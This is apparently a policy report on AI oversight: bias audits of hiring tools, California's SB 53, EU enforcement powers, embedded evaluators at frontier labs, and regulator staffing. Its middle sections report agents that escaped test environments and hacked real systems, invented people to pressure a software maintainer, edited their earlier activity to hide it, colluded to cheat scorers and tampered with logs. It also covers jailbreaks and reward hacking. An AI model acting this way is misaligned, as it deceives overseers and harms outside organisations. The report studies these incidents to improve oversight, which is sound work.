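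Pooling matters because two employers can use the same tool in different ways. For tools that give candidates a score, the law requires auditors to calculate the share of each group that scores above the median. Suppose 100 men and 100 women take an automated test, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The women's impact ratio is 48/52, or 0.92, which looks fine. That ratio is accurate for an employer that interviews everyone above the median. An employer that interviews only the ten highest scorers, eight men and two women, has an actual ratio of 0.25 but can post the same audit.

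This risk is system-specific, even though the system is very simple. The bias depends on both the tool and the employer's cut-off, but the checklist has no item for the cut-off. A writer who anticipated the problem could add one, but the checklist would need more items if the employer also used a second tool to rank the remaining candidates or had a manager read the scores before the interviews.

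Cen and Alur (2024) observe in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* that the city's rules also let auditors decide how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. One audit firm declared that tools had "passed" its standards, including some for which it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that firm had failed anybody, but they could see only the audits that employers chose to post, so failures may have stayed private. Auditors in Gujarat had the same reason to be lenient before the reforms there.

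### What frontier developers have to file

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it puts extra duties on "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) sets out what they owe:

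- A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and review it every year. It must normally also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models every three months.
- Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report, give employees a way to report dangers, and tell them their rights.
- Every frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at immediate risk.

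An official could check most of these items without knowing how a model works. The framework is harder to check, because it has to explain how the company sets risk thresholds and reduces risks, but the company chooses the thresholds. Coglianese and Lazer call this approach management-based regulation and identify its weakness, which is that someone at the state has to be able to recognize a bad plan.

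Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend SB 53's design in *Trust but Verify*, a guide to putting the law into practice. They argue that lawmakers may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, and may leave people exposed if they wait. They see SB 53 as a way to gather evidence in the meantime, by trusting companies to design their own precautions and giving the government power to check their claims. This is a reasonable way to write rules when nobody knows enough. They also concede that California needs to become better able to evaluate models and to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

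The second concession matters because the law failed an early test of this kind. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law's wording suggests why. A developer's loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and breaking into a company's computers would not normally injure anyone. The law also covers stolen model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls.

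That list was written with models escaping control in mind, but the expected result seems to have been casualties, and the first prominent case was a break-in. California's attorney general calls it a "loss of control", although on the state's own reading, its AI safety law did not require OpenAI to report the incident.

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Pho that the governor should have signed his earlier and broader bill, SB 1047. SB 1047 also had a section on third-party audits, which SB 53 left out, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). Two California laws have since begun to set standards for independent AI auditors, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*.

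New York's equivalent for frontier developers, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has passed a similar law. California, New York and Illinois all rely on published safety frameworks and incident reports. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is a good argument for letting developers write their own frameworks, but a weaker one for incident reporting, because a legal definition of an "incident" is itself a detailed rule, and California's was out of date within seven months.

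The European Union's AI Office has escalating powers over general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information (Article 91 of the AI Act), conduct evaluations (Article 92), and order providers to comply, reduce a risk, or restrict or withdraw the model (Article 93).

Under the EU AI Act, an official can use a checklist to review a developer's documents, and can require the developer to act if a required document is missing. But the Commission can make a developer reduce a systemic risk under Article 93 only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. A complete set of documents is not enough. The Act therefore uses checklists to establish that a company has done its paperwork, and expert evaluation to establish that a model is dangerous. This division is sensible in principle, but it fails if the AI Office rarely has the staff to carry out evaluations.

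There is very little evidence so far about how these powers are enforced. The EU's powers were four months old in December 2026. No penalty under SB 53 appears to have become public by then, and in February Wiener himself had said it was too soon to judge the law. The fines may be too small to matter. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just qualifies as large and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of annual revenue.

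### Scores that somebody has to interpret

A standard test is a kind of checklist that measures the model instead of the paperwork, but its results can still depend heavily on judgement. In June 2026 METR estimated the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. METR got 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored the runs in which the model cheated.

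A model cheats when it gets the scoring program to accept a result without doing the task as intended. The horizon comes out shorter if testers count cheated runs as failures than if they count them as successes. Both choices are defensible, because a model that cheats has not shown that it can do the work, but getting around the scorer can take considerable skill, and for some dangers that skill is the main concern.

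Suppose a regulator's form required extra precautions for any model with a time horizon above 40 hours. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below or far above that threshold on the same set of runs, depending on the scoring rule. The regulator could make results comparable between developers by fixing the rule in advance, but it would still need someone to read the runs, because one model might cheat by exploiting a trivial bug and another by breaking into a protected system.

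The tests can also be wrong. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found many faulty tasks in two standard coding benchmarks, the fixed sets of programming problems that developers use to compare models. If 20 of a benchmark's 100 problems reject correct answers, a model that always writes correct code would score 80. A model that scores 95 must have passed at least 15 of the faulty problems in some other way, perhaps because it saw the expected answers during training. An official comparing scores would rank the second model higher, but an expert would want to know how it passed the faulty problems.

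Scorecards that rate whole companies have a similar problem. Two people should nearly always agree on whether a company has named its web crawler, a question in Stanford's transparency index, but they would agree much less often on whether its safety plan is any good. Designers can usually make a scorecard more consistent by choosing plainer questions, though the plainest questions tend to reveal the least about danger.

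The Future of Life Institute's survey includes some harder questions, but it relies on the companies' own answers, and even a true answer can miss a danger. For example, the break-in at Hugging Face happened while OpenAI was still testing its agents, a stage that the survey's question about outside testing before release doesn't cover. One incident can't show that grades based on such surveys are worthless. Testing whether they predict conduct would require comparing them with later failures, and with only a handful of frontier companies, that comparison would provide only weak evidence for years.

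### What a cheap check can catch

The New York audits also show that checklists are good for requiring calculations that are easy enough to automate once an auditor has the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, describe software that their audit company built to do these calculations. They also report problems with the data's reliability and the law's choice of measures, which software alone can't fix.

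Gerchick and colleagues could combine 116 audits by 11 firms into one dataset because every auditor had to report the same ratio. They found that 53 percent of the audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. Nobody could have calculated this if each employer had described its fairness in its own words. Companies published unflattering figures because the law required a specific number.

Those figures may now have legal consequences. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to state expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effect, even if nobody intended it. If an employer publishes a ratio of 0.5 under the city's rule and keeps using the tool, a rejected applicant's lawyer has initial evidence for a claim. The employer could still defend the tool as necessary for the job.

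An Illinois statute combines a general prohibition with a specific one. Since January 2026, it has barred employers from using AI in a way that has a discriminatory effect, and from using applicants' zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected characteristic. The zip code ban is a good checklist item because the shortcut is well known and any hiring tool might use it. If a vendor switches to commuting distance, that ban may no longer help, but the general prohibition still applies. Illinois does not require bias audits, and neither does a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027, so regulators in those states may have less published evidence to work from.

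The problems that Gerchick and colleagues found would take very different amounts of skill to notice.

| Problem | How common it was | What a reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| No date for the tool's first use, which the law requires | 86% of audits | The list of required items |
| An impact ratio above 1, which the legal definition rules out | 54% of audits | The formula |
| Applicants of unknown race or sex | 83% of audits | Some arithmetic, to see how much they could matter |
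| Invented applicants or scores | Some of the 16% of reports that used test data | Enough statistics to understand the auditor's method |
| An employer's cut-off far from the median | Unknown | The employer's own data, and probably a conversation |

A careful clerk could find the first two. If the city's 32 companies resembled this sample, most of them had left out a date that the law requires, yet the department reported a single case of non-compliance. That is a failure to use the checklist rather than a fault in the checklist itself. A small overseer could avoid it by having a second person recheck a random fifth of the files.

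Better clerks would not have helped with the last row, with the Hugging Face break-in, which California's list of incidents did not cover, or with a model that cheats in a way the people who wrote the scorer never considered. In each case the danger was specific to one system, and a reviewer would have had to examine that system to see it. These cases do not show that a close review would have succeeded, because nobody carried one out.

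For hiring tools, at least, New York could realistically check how often a tool with a respectable ratio turns out to be unfair in use. If a demonstration and an interview took three expert-days for each of the 44 published reports, the total would be 132 days, or less than four days for each member of the department's new division. The larger number of employers that have published nothing would be harder to check, because the department would first have to find out which of them use such tools.

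## What close work between evaluators and AI developers has found

Nobody has examined New York's hiring tools closely, but outside experts have tested frontier models for about three years, and some now work in the developers' offices. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had tested more than 30 models by the end of 2025, according to its director (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). The American evaluator CAISSI, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had testing agreements with five developers by May 2026.

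### From access terms to publication

Before a pre-deployment evaluation, the evaluator and the developer have to agree on access, including which version of the model the testers get and which safeguards stay on. AISI receives models under voluntary agreements, Country News reported, so the developer decides whether and when to hand one over. For cyber tests, AISI can switch off the developer's classifiers, which are filters meant to prevent misuse. This lets testers learn what the model could do for somebody who got past the filters, while tests with the filters on show how hard they are to get past.

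The testers then design the tests. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that some evaluations measure what a model can do, others look for bad behaviour such as lying, and others examine the company's safety procedures. The simplest kind is a set of questions. AISI tests agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks where an agent might have to work alone through many steps to find protected data. The testers decide which tools the agent gets, how much computing power it can use and what counts as success, and each of these choices can change the result.

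Outside evaluators often focus on testing the developer's own claims. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm claims about critical capabilities and safeguards, or to add evidence about them. This gives testers a clear target, but may leave them little time to look for dangers the developer made no claims about.

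Patricia Paskov, of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, told NPR that evaluations can give developers feedback through a cycle of testing, fixing and retesting before they decide whether to release a model. The cycle doesn't always finish. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.5, AISI's experts took six hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a general way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed this. But AISI couldn't properly test the final version, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

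Findings reach the public through the evaluator's report or through the system card, a document that a developer publishes about a new model. In September 2026 OpenAI set out seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives the company time to fix problems before publication (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could use, but it is harder to justify for a finding about the company's own conduct, which the public might need to know before the model is released.

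### Nineteen actions outside the test

In July 2026 AISI ran seven models on two cyber ranges, one new and one existing, to compare the ranges. The 122 runs had open internet access, and the developers' cyber classifiers were switched off. On the morning of 28 July AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of the test systems. AISI stopped every run within about an hour, and its staff began to read through what the agents had done.

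AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions, in 10 of the runs, that went beyond the test and targeted real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used software project. It invented several people and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also left messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it left behind. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of resulting harm.

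| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These results don't establish that Mythos 5 does this in a fifth of its runs. The runs influenced each other because one agent left material that others picked up, and most of the actions came from a single line of activity. AISI had also set up some tasks incorrectly, which led the agent to believe it could not solve them without going out of bounds. These errors don't explain all the misbehavior, since some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. AISI doesn't know to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional test.

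A fixed list would very probably have missed this. The exercise was meant to compare two ranges, and a form with the line "challenge solved: yes or no" would not record that an agent impersonated strangers. AISI had not told the agents to avoid manipulating people, because with earlier models it wasn't clear that this instruction was needed. Somebody had to read the run records to see how the separate actions fitted together.

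However, AISI's evaluators didn't spot the behaviour by watching the test. A general security alarm went off, and the close reading came afterwards. AISI already used tight network controls in all its other evaluations, so a one-line rule requiring them in every evaluation might have prevented the incident. The episode is equally good evidence that experts are needed to understand a new danger and that they need a checklist when they set up a test.

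AISI has since turned much of what it learned into rules. Its staff must now justify any internet access, monitor evaluations as they run, and check that an agent can solve the task in the intended way. AISI also plans to have the nonprofit evaluator METR review the incident independently; few overseers have asked outsiders to examine their mistakes.

### Six days of investigation at OpenAI

METR had already investigated the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to work out independently what the agents had done and why. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI.

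AI agents were supposed to be taking ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test, according to a summary by Greenblatt (2026). They then spent days working together to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. Between 7 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used an unauthorised message board.

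An overseer's form might well have included the line "each agent runs in its own sandbox", and OpenAI could have ticked it truthfully. The score would have been misleading too, because anyone who reads only the total would mistake successful cheating for skill. The investigators had to read the agents' messages and reasoning to learn that the agents were cooperating and what they were trying to achieve.

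But the investigators arrived after the break-in, so their work shows that close study can explain a failure, not that it would have prevented one. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI at first gave them only two days on site and later invited them back twice. Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the analysis they delegated to AI agents was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

METR has since called for fuller investigations of such incidents to find out whether particular training runs reinforced the bad behaviour, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. The Decoder reports that this could take weeks or months, although a narrower inquiry could establish basic facts sooner. A small overseer couldn't do many investigations that long, so it would have to choose which incidents to investigate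 fully.

Wijk and colleagues stated that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions. This helps readers, who otherwise can't tell whether a gap in a report hides something serious. The statement covers only material the investigators saw and then had to leave out, not records that OpenAI never showed them.

### Documents that existed but didn't persuade

Some of METR's most useful findings came from reading developers' documents. In May 2026, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report on AI research and development and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, the way the questions were framed, and the difficulty of getting accurate answers. It also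 thought Anthropic's argument overlooked a way AI could substantially speed up AI research.

METR's reviewers could see the weakness in that report because they had run similar surveys themselves. An official with a checklist would have given it full marks, since it existed, discussed the right risk and cited evidence. Reviewers of safety cases need the kind of judgement METR's reviewers used, which seems to require less time and access than an investigation on the developer's premises.

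Reviews can also lead to better documents. METR (2026) examined two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, one dated 11 February and one it received on 3 March. METR expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the later version. It also saw an unredacted copy, so it could judge evidence that other readers could not.

METR has also tried an approach between a checklist and a deep study of one company. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw text in which the models reason before answering. METR used this access to assess whether AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. The assessment window was four weeks. An evaluator that makes the same basic request to every company can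 compare them to some extent and still follow up on anything that looks odd. A small overseer could copy this more easily than a four-month stay at each developer.

### What thorough testing costs

In July 2026 AISI warned that developers and policymakers who rely on cheaper tests may underestimate what models can do. It said people should interpret any estimate of a model's cyber risk in light of the computing budget behind it. "The most informative evaluations may be expensive", it wrote, as quoted in MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

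Suppose an agent succeeds at an attack in one attempt out of 50. If testers make only ten attempts, they will see no success about 82 percent of the time (0.98¹⁰) and may report that the model can't do it. With 200 attempts, they would miss it less than 2 percent of the time. But 200 attempts cost 20 times as much as ten, so an overseer with a fixed budget could test only a twentieth as many models, a tradeoff that a criminal with one target and plenty of money doesn't face.

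Even an expensive test may provide little information about ordinary use. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make results informative outside the test's specific settings. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said the results vary more as testers move from a model to a whole system and then to several agents working together. Working closely with a developer might help, because an evaluator inside the company can look at how people there use a model.

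Another drawback is that contracts between developers and evaluators can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, which drew on one such contract. Companies legitimately worry that an evaluator could take valuable secrets to a rival, but readers may need the same information to judge the risk.

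Developers and evaluators also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This would be expensive in a field with so few experts, and it could leave each evaluator knowing little about the rest of the industry, as happened to the resident inspectors at Davis-Besse.

### When the tests reached real companies

Outside testing also caused harm in 2026. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cyber evaluations. The models reached the open internet from test environments that were supposed to be sealed, then got into outside organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. OpenAI also reported two incidents in which third-party evaluations let models act beyond the intended environment, as summarised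 in Collab365's *OpenAI tightens controls after third-party cyber evaluation incidents*.

These incidents show that more outside testing can also add risk. Each extra evaluator runs a powerful model with some of its safeguards off, and may have weaker security than the developer. Anthropic paused outside cyber testing after the incidents and announced on 31 August that it had resumed with new controls, according to Captain Compliance's *Anthropic Resumes External AI Cybersecurity Testing After Claude Incidents* (2026). The pause also reduced the protection that outside testing gives the public.

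OpenAI responded by revising how high-risk tests handle scope, isolation, credentials, monitoring and stopping conditions. The hazard is much the same in every cyber test, whichever model is being tested, so Kaplow's conditions for a worthwhile rule are met unusually well. The revisions are already close to a checklist. Even without much expertise of its own, a small overseer that commissions tests could require every evaluator to take these precautions, though it would need someone competent to confirm that the test environment is sealed.

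### Whether anyone acts on the results

A finding reduces risk only if somebody with power over the model acts on it. In June 2026 the US government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These were among the most important government decisions yet about particular models, and CAISI was the government's specialist in testing them.

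CAISI's tests seem to have had little influence. CAISI apparently tested the Anthropic model days before it went offline, and the centre's head, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on what the model could do. But Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the decision as the outcome of a struggle for influence among White House officials, cabinet secretaries and business leaders. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic the following Monday, while more senior people pressed the Commerce Department on whether to reopen access.

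This account depends partly on unnamed sources, and outsiders can't check how much a test result influenced a private discussion. But it fits how the administration treated CAISI in the months before. In April the White House removed the centre's newly chosen leader, Collin Burns, after four days. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about CAISI's agreements with xAI, Google and Microsoft. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models.

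Transformer reports that people widely regard CAISI's technical staff as among the best in Washington, so a lack of expertise is not the obvious explanation. Like CAISI, AISI has no direct regulatory powers, but it is much better connected within its government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI also has far more money and staff, so it is hard to say how much those connections matter by themselves.

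The system cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. But developers write the system cards, and CAISI could no longer publish its own account, so it may have found problems that the companies fixed privately. Even so, an overseer struggles to justify a larger budget when nobody can see its findings.

AISI found a serious flaw in GPT-5.5's safeguards, and OpenAI says it fixed the flaw before release. Beaumont describes similar work on biological risks in 2025, when AISI's testing with OpenAI and Anthropic revealed dozens of vulnerabilities. He says AISI's collaboration with developers has led to "concrete mitigations". AISI has an obvious interest in presenting its work as useful, and it could not confirm the final GPT-5.5 fix, but the developers also credit AISI in their own documents.

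OpenAI could repair a safeguard and still release GPT-5.5, so AISI didn't need any legal power to get a response. An evaluator would need much more influence to persuade a developer to cancel a release, or a government to allow one against its political instincts. The 2026 cases provide reasonable evidence that evaluators can get specific flaws fixed, but hardly any that they can stop a release.

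### Four levels of assurance

An evaluation's value also depends on how much the evaluators had to take on trust. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. At the lower levels, auditors can mainly draw conclusions about the properties of a particular system, while at the higher levels they make fewer assumptions and examine the whole company.

Level 1 matches the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for frontier AI in general. They want the leading developers to reach level 2 soon, which requires more access to private information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at risks across the company. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet possible, for technical and organisational reasons. At level 4, auditors could rule out the possibility that the company was deceiving them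 about anything important.

A label like this would prevent some misunderstandings. "Independently tested" could mean seven days with one model or months with access to staff and records, and a buyer or a minister can't easily tell which. But the label could become a formality. A company could advertise a level 2 audit that covered the right range of subjects, even if the auditors asked only dull questions. Brundage and colleagues share that worry and want auditors to set their own criteria and adjust the scope as issues come up.

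The plan combines periodic deep assessments of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, with reviews after a major release or serious incident and automatic monitoring of software that changes from day to day, so auditors don't have to study everything closely all the time. This is a sensible division for a small overseer because it saves experts for the work that machines and clerks are least able to do. It is still only a proposal, and several of the people who wrote it work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would benefit from more demand for audits.

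### From the September pledges to December

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to embed independent evaluators in his company. Sam Altman of OpenAI quickly promised the same and spoke of "employee-like access". At the end of the month, both companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement in which six companies agreed to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

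The companies and evaluators then had to agree on terms. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", but two people told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were both still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic disputed that this described all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. By 8 October the talks with Anthropic seemed to have progressed.

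A week later, Anthropic announced that METR had begun work there. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own (Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026)).

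METR is the only evaluator in the highest of Anthropic's three access tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can still publish without approval. Groups in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need permission to publish, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic told Reuters that it reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they establish a working relationship. This protects Anthropic's secrets but gives unfamiliar critics the least freedom to publish.

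OpenAI announced its own first agreements, with four research groups, on 16 November. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that the access is not comparable to an employee's. The arrangements differ greatly.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Models, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert controls | Quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
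| Access | Broadly that of the internal risk teams | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and records |
| Talking to staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Pre-approved staff, or others once OpenAI knows | Pre-approved researchers |
| Publishing | No prior approval, limited redactions | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information | The same, and no results about internal-only models |

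The restriction on internal-only models could matter a great deal because the agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing. Under terms like Transluce's, the public might never read an assessment of such a model. The full findings will at least go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

OpenAI's other two assessors also have limited tasks. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. thezvi points out that none of the four assessors has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments.

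In an interview for Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and said that employees help outsiders find their blind spots. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that assessors can ask to speak to more people.

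By December 2026 there was little to judge these programmes on except their terms. Transluce's six-week pilot began in early December and Apollo's project lasts four months, so neither will finish before 2027. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow the pilot with a longer assessment and broader access in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details.

### The capture objection

Critics think that evaluators in this position will go easy on their hosts. The developers choose the evaluators and can decline to renew the arrangement. Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was Faculty, Accenture's AI business. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, and Anthropic pays for its work. In an open letter, several evaluators said that nobody should assess a company from inside while doing other substantial business with it, according to Tom's Guide.

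Employees can come under pressure as well. In October OpenAI fired three people who worked on safety. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information (CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) gives both accounts). Outsiders can't tell who is right. But Korbak had been the technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in, and colleagues who saw him leave may well be more careful about what they tell future investigators.

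Evaluators may also be too few to be effective, even if they are completely independent. Anthropic compared its arrangement with METR to the way regulators place permanent inspectors in the largest banks. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs replied that banks get whole teams of examiners with decades of established process, and that six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

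Krell is probably right that six people can't audit all of Anthropic, but they don't have to if they choose well what to examine and say plainly what they left out. The bank comparison has a greater weakness, which is that bank examiners have a legal right to be there, while METR is there because Anthropic invited it.

There is some evidence against the charge of capture. METR had already reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports when it publicly rejected part of one in May 2026. Five months later, Anthropic gave it more access than any other evaluator. This is only one evaluator at one company, however, and METR's staff had not yet spent months sharing an office with the people they were judging.

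Financial ties between evaluators and developers are easier to deal with than friendships. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. Brundage and colleagues want other ways to pay for audits, a waiting period for people who move between auditors and developers, and standard terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. Random assignment and central payment worked well for Gujarat's auditors, but nobody has yet arranged either for frontier AI.

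Publishing the terms also gives outsiders something to check. Transluce has promised to report which access it requested, which requests OpenAI approved or refused, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Readers could then see whether OpenAI had refused the most important requests.

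## How many staff overseers have, and what expertise they need

Public overseers of AI developers have between a few dozen and a few hundred staff, many of whom are not technical specialists. In late July 2026, days before the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers, the unit that would evaluate the most advanced models had 36 people.

### Headcounts and budgets

The available figures come from different dates and don't all count the same thing.

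| Overseer | Staff | Technical staff | Budget | Duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | About 250 (August 2025) | Over 100 (July 2026) | £66m a year (current figure) | Tests models, researches safeguards and advises government |
| EU AI Office | Over 140 (2026, before August), with 71 in the two enforcement units (July 2026) | Most of the safety unit, which has 36 to just over 40 people (2026) | €46.5m (reported in 2025) | Enforces EU rules on general-purpose models |
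| US CAISSI | Perhaps 20 to 35 (estimate explained below) | Probably most | About $15m (2026 financial year), $10m (November 2026) | Tests models under voluntary agreements and develops standards |
| New York City's new technology division | 36 (announced September 2026) | Data scientists, technologists and economists | $4m at first | Serves the department that enforces the city's hiring-software law, among many others |

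The figures for the AI Security Institute (AISI) are the most reliable. The annual report of DSIT, the government department that runs AISI, gives the number of technical staff (DSIT, 2026). AISI itself lists its yearly funding and its priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing facilities. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* gives an older total of 250 staff, about 90 of them technical at the time.

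Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office had over 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives a slightly lower figure for what is probably the same unit. The safety unit and the regulation and compliance unit have 71 people combined, according to Politis (*EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*). So about half of the office works on other things, which the European Commission says include promoting AI innovation in Europe.

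The office is adding staff, but reports disagree about when. Fortune (2026) wrote on 31 July that the office was expanding by 38 people, while Politis expected about 40 posts to become available during 2027. These may well be the same jobs, in which case the office started enforcing the law months before most of the new staff could arrive.

CAISI's headcount is harder to find than its budget, which limits how many people it can employ. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, puts the budget at $15 million a year, counting $10 million from Congress and half of a $10 million loan spread over two financial years. The loan period ended in September 2026, which is presumably why the Associated Press reported a budget of only $10 million in November.

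The think tank estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in full. It adds 10 percent for other overheads, then 18 percent of that total for contracts and computing. At the resulting cost of about $454,000 per employee, $15 million would pay for 33 people and $10 million for 22. CAISSI could have more staff if it pays less than the estimate or borrows people from other agencies.

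Each departure matters in a body of that size. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that Fall resigned in July 2026 after three months as director, and that the head of CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), took over as acting director. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* reports that in October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, which would be about one in seven of its staff if it has 22 people.

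National regulators in Europe oversee most AI systems that the AI Office doesn't. They can request documents, evaluate systems and impose fines (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Germany has given the central role to its Federal Network Agency, which also regulates telecoms and energy, and has left AI in financial services to the financial regulator, BaFin (The Legal 500, *AI In HR*, 2026). The AI Act requires member states to give these authorities adequate technical staff but doesn't specify how many. BaFin's staff already understand lending and insurance, so they mainly need to learn about AI.

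### Why hiring is slow, and what AISI did differently

The most obvious obstacle to hiring technical staff is pay. AI Office job postings in 2025 offered between $55,000 and $120,000, with very little tax. Transformer notes that this is decent by academic standards, but that technical staff at the top AI companies can easily earn more than a million dollars. The American government pays better than the EU, up to $195,200 on its ordinary scale in Washington in 2025, but that is still a small fraction of what a developer can offer.

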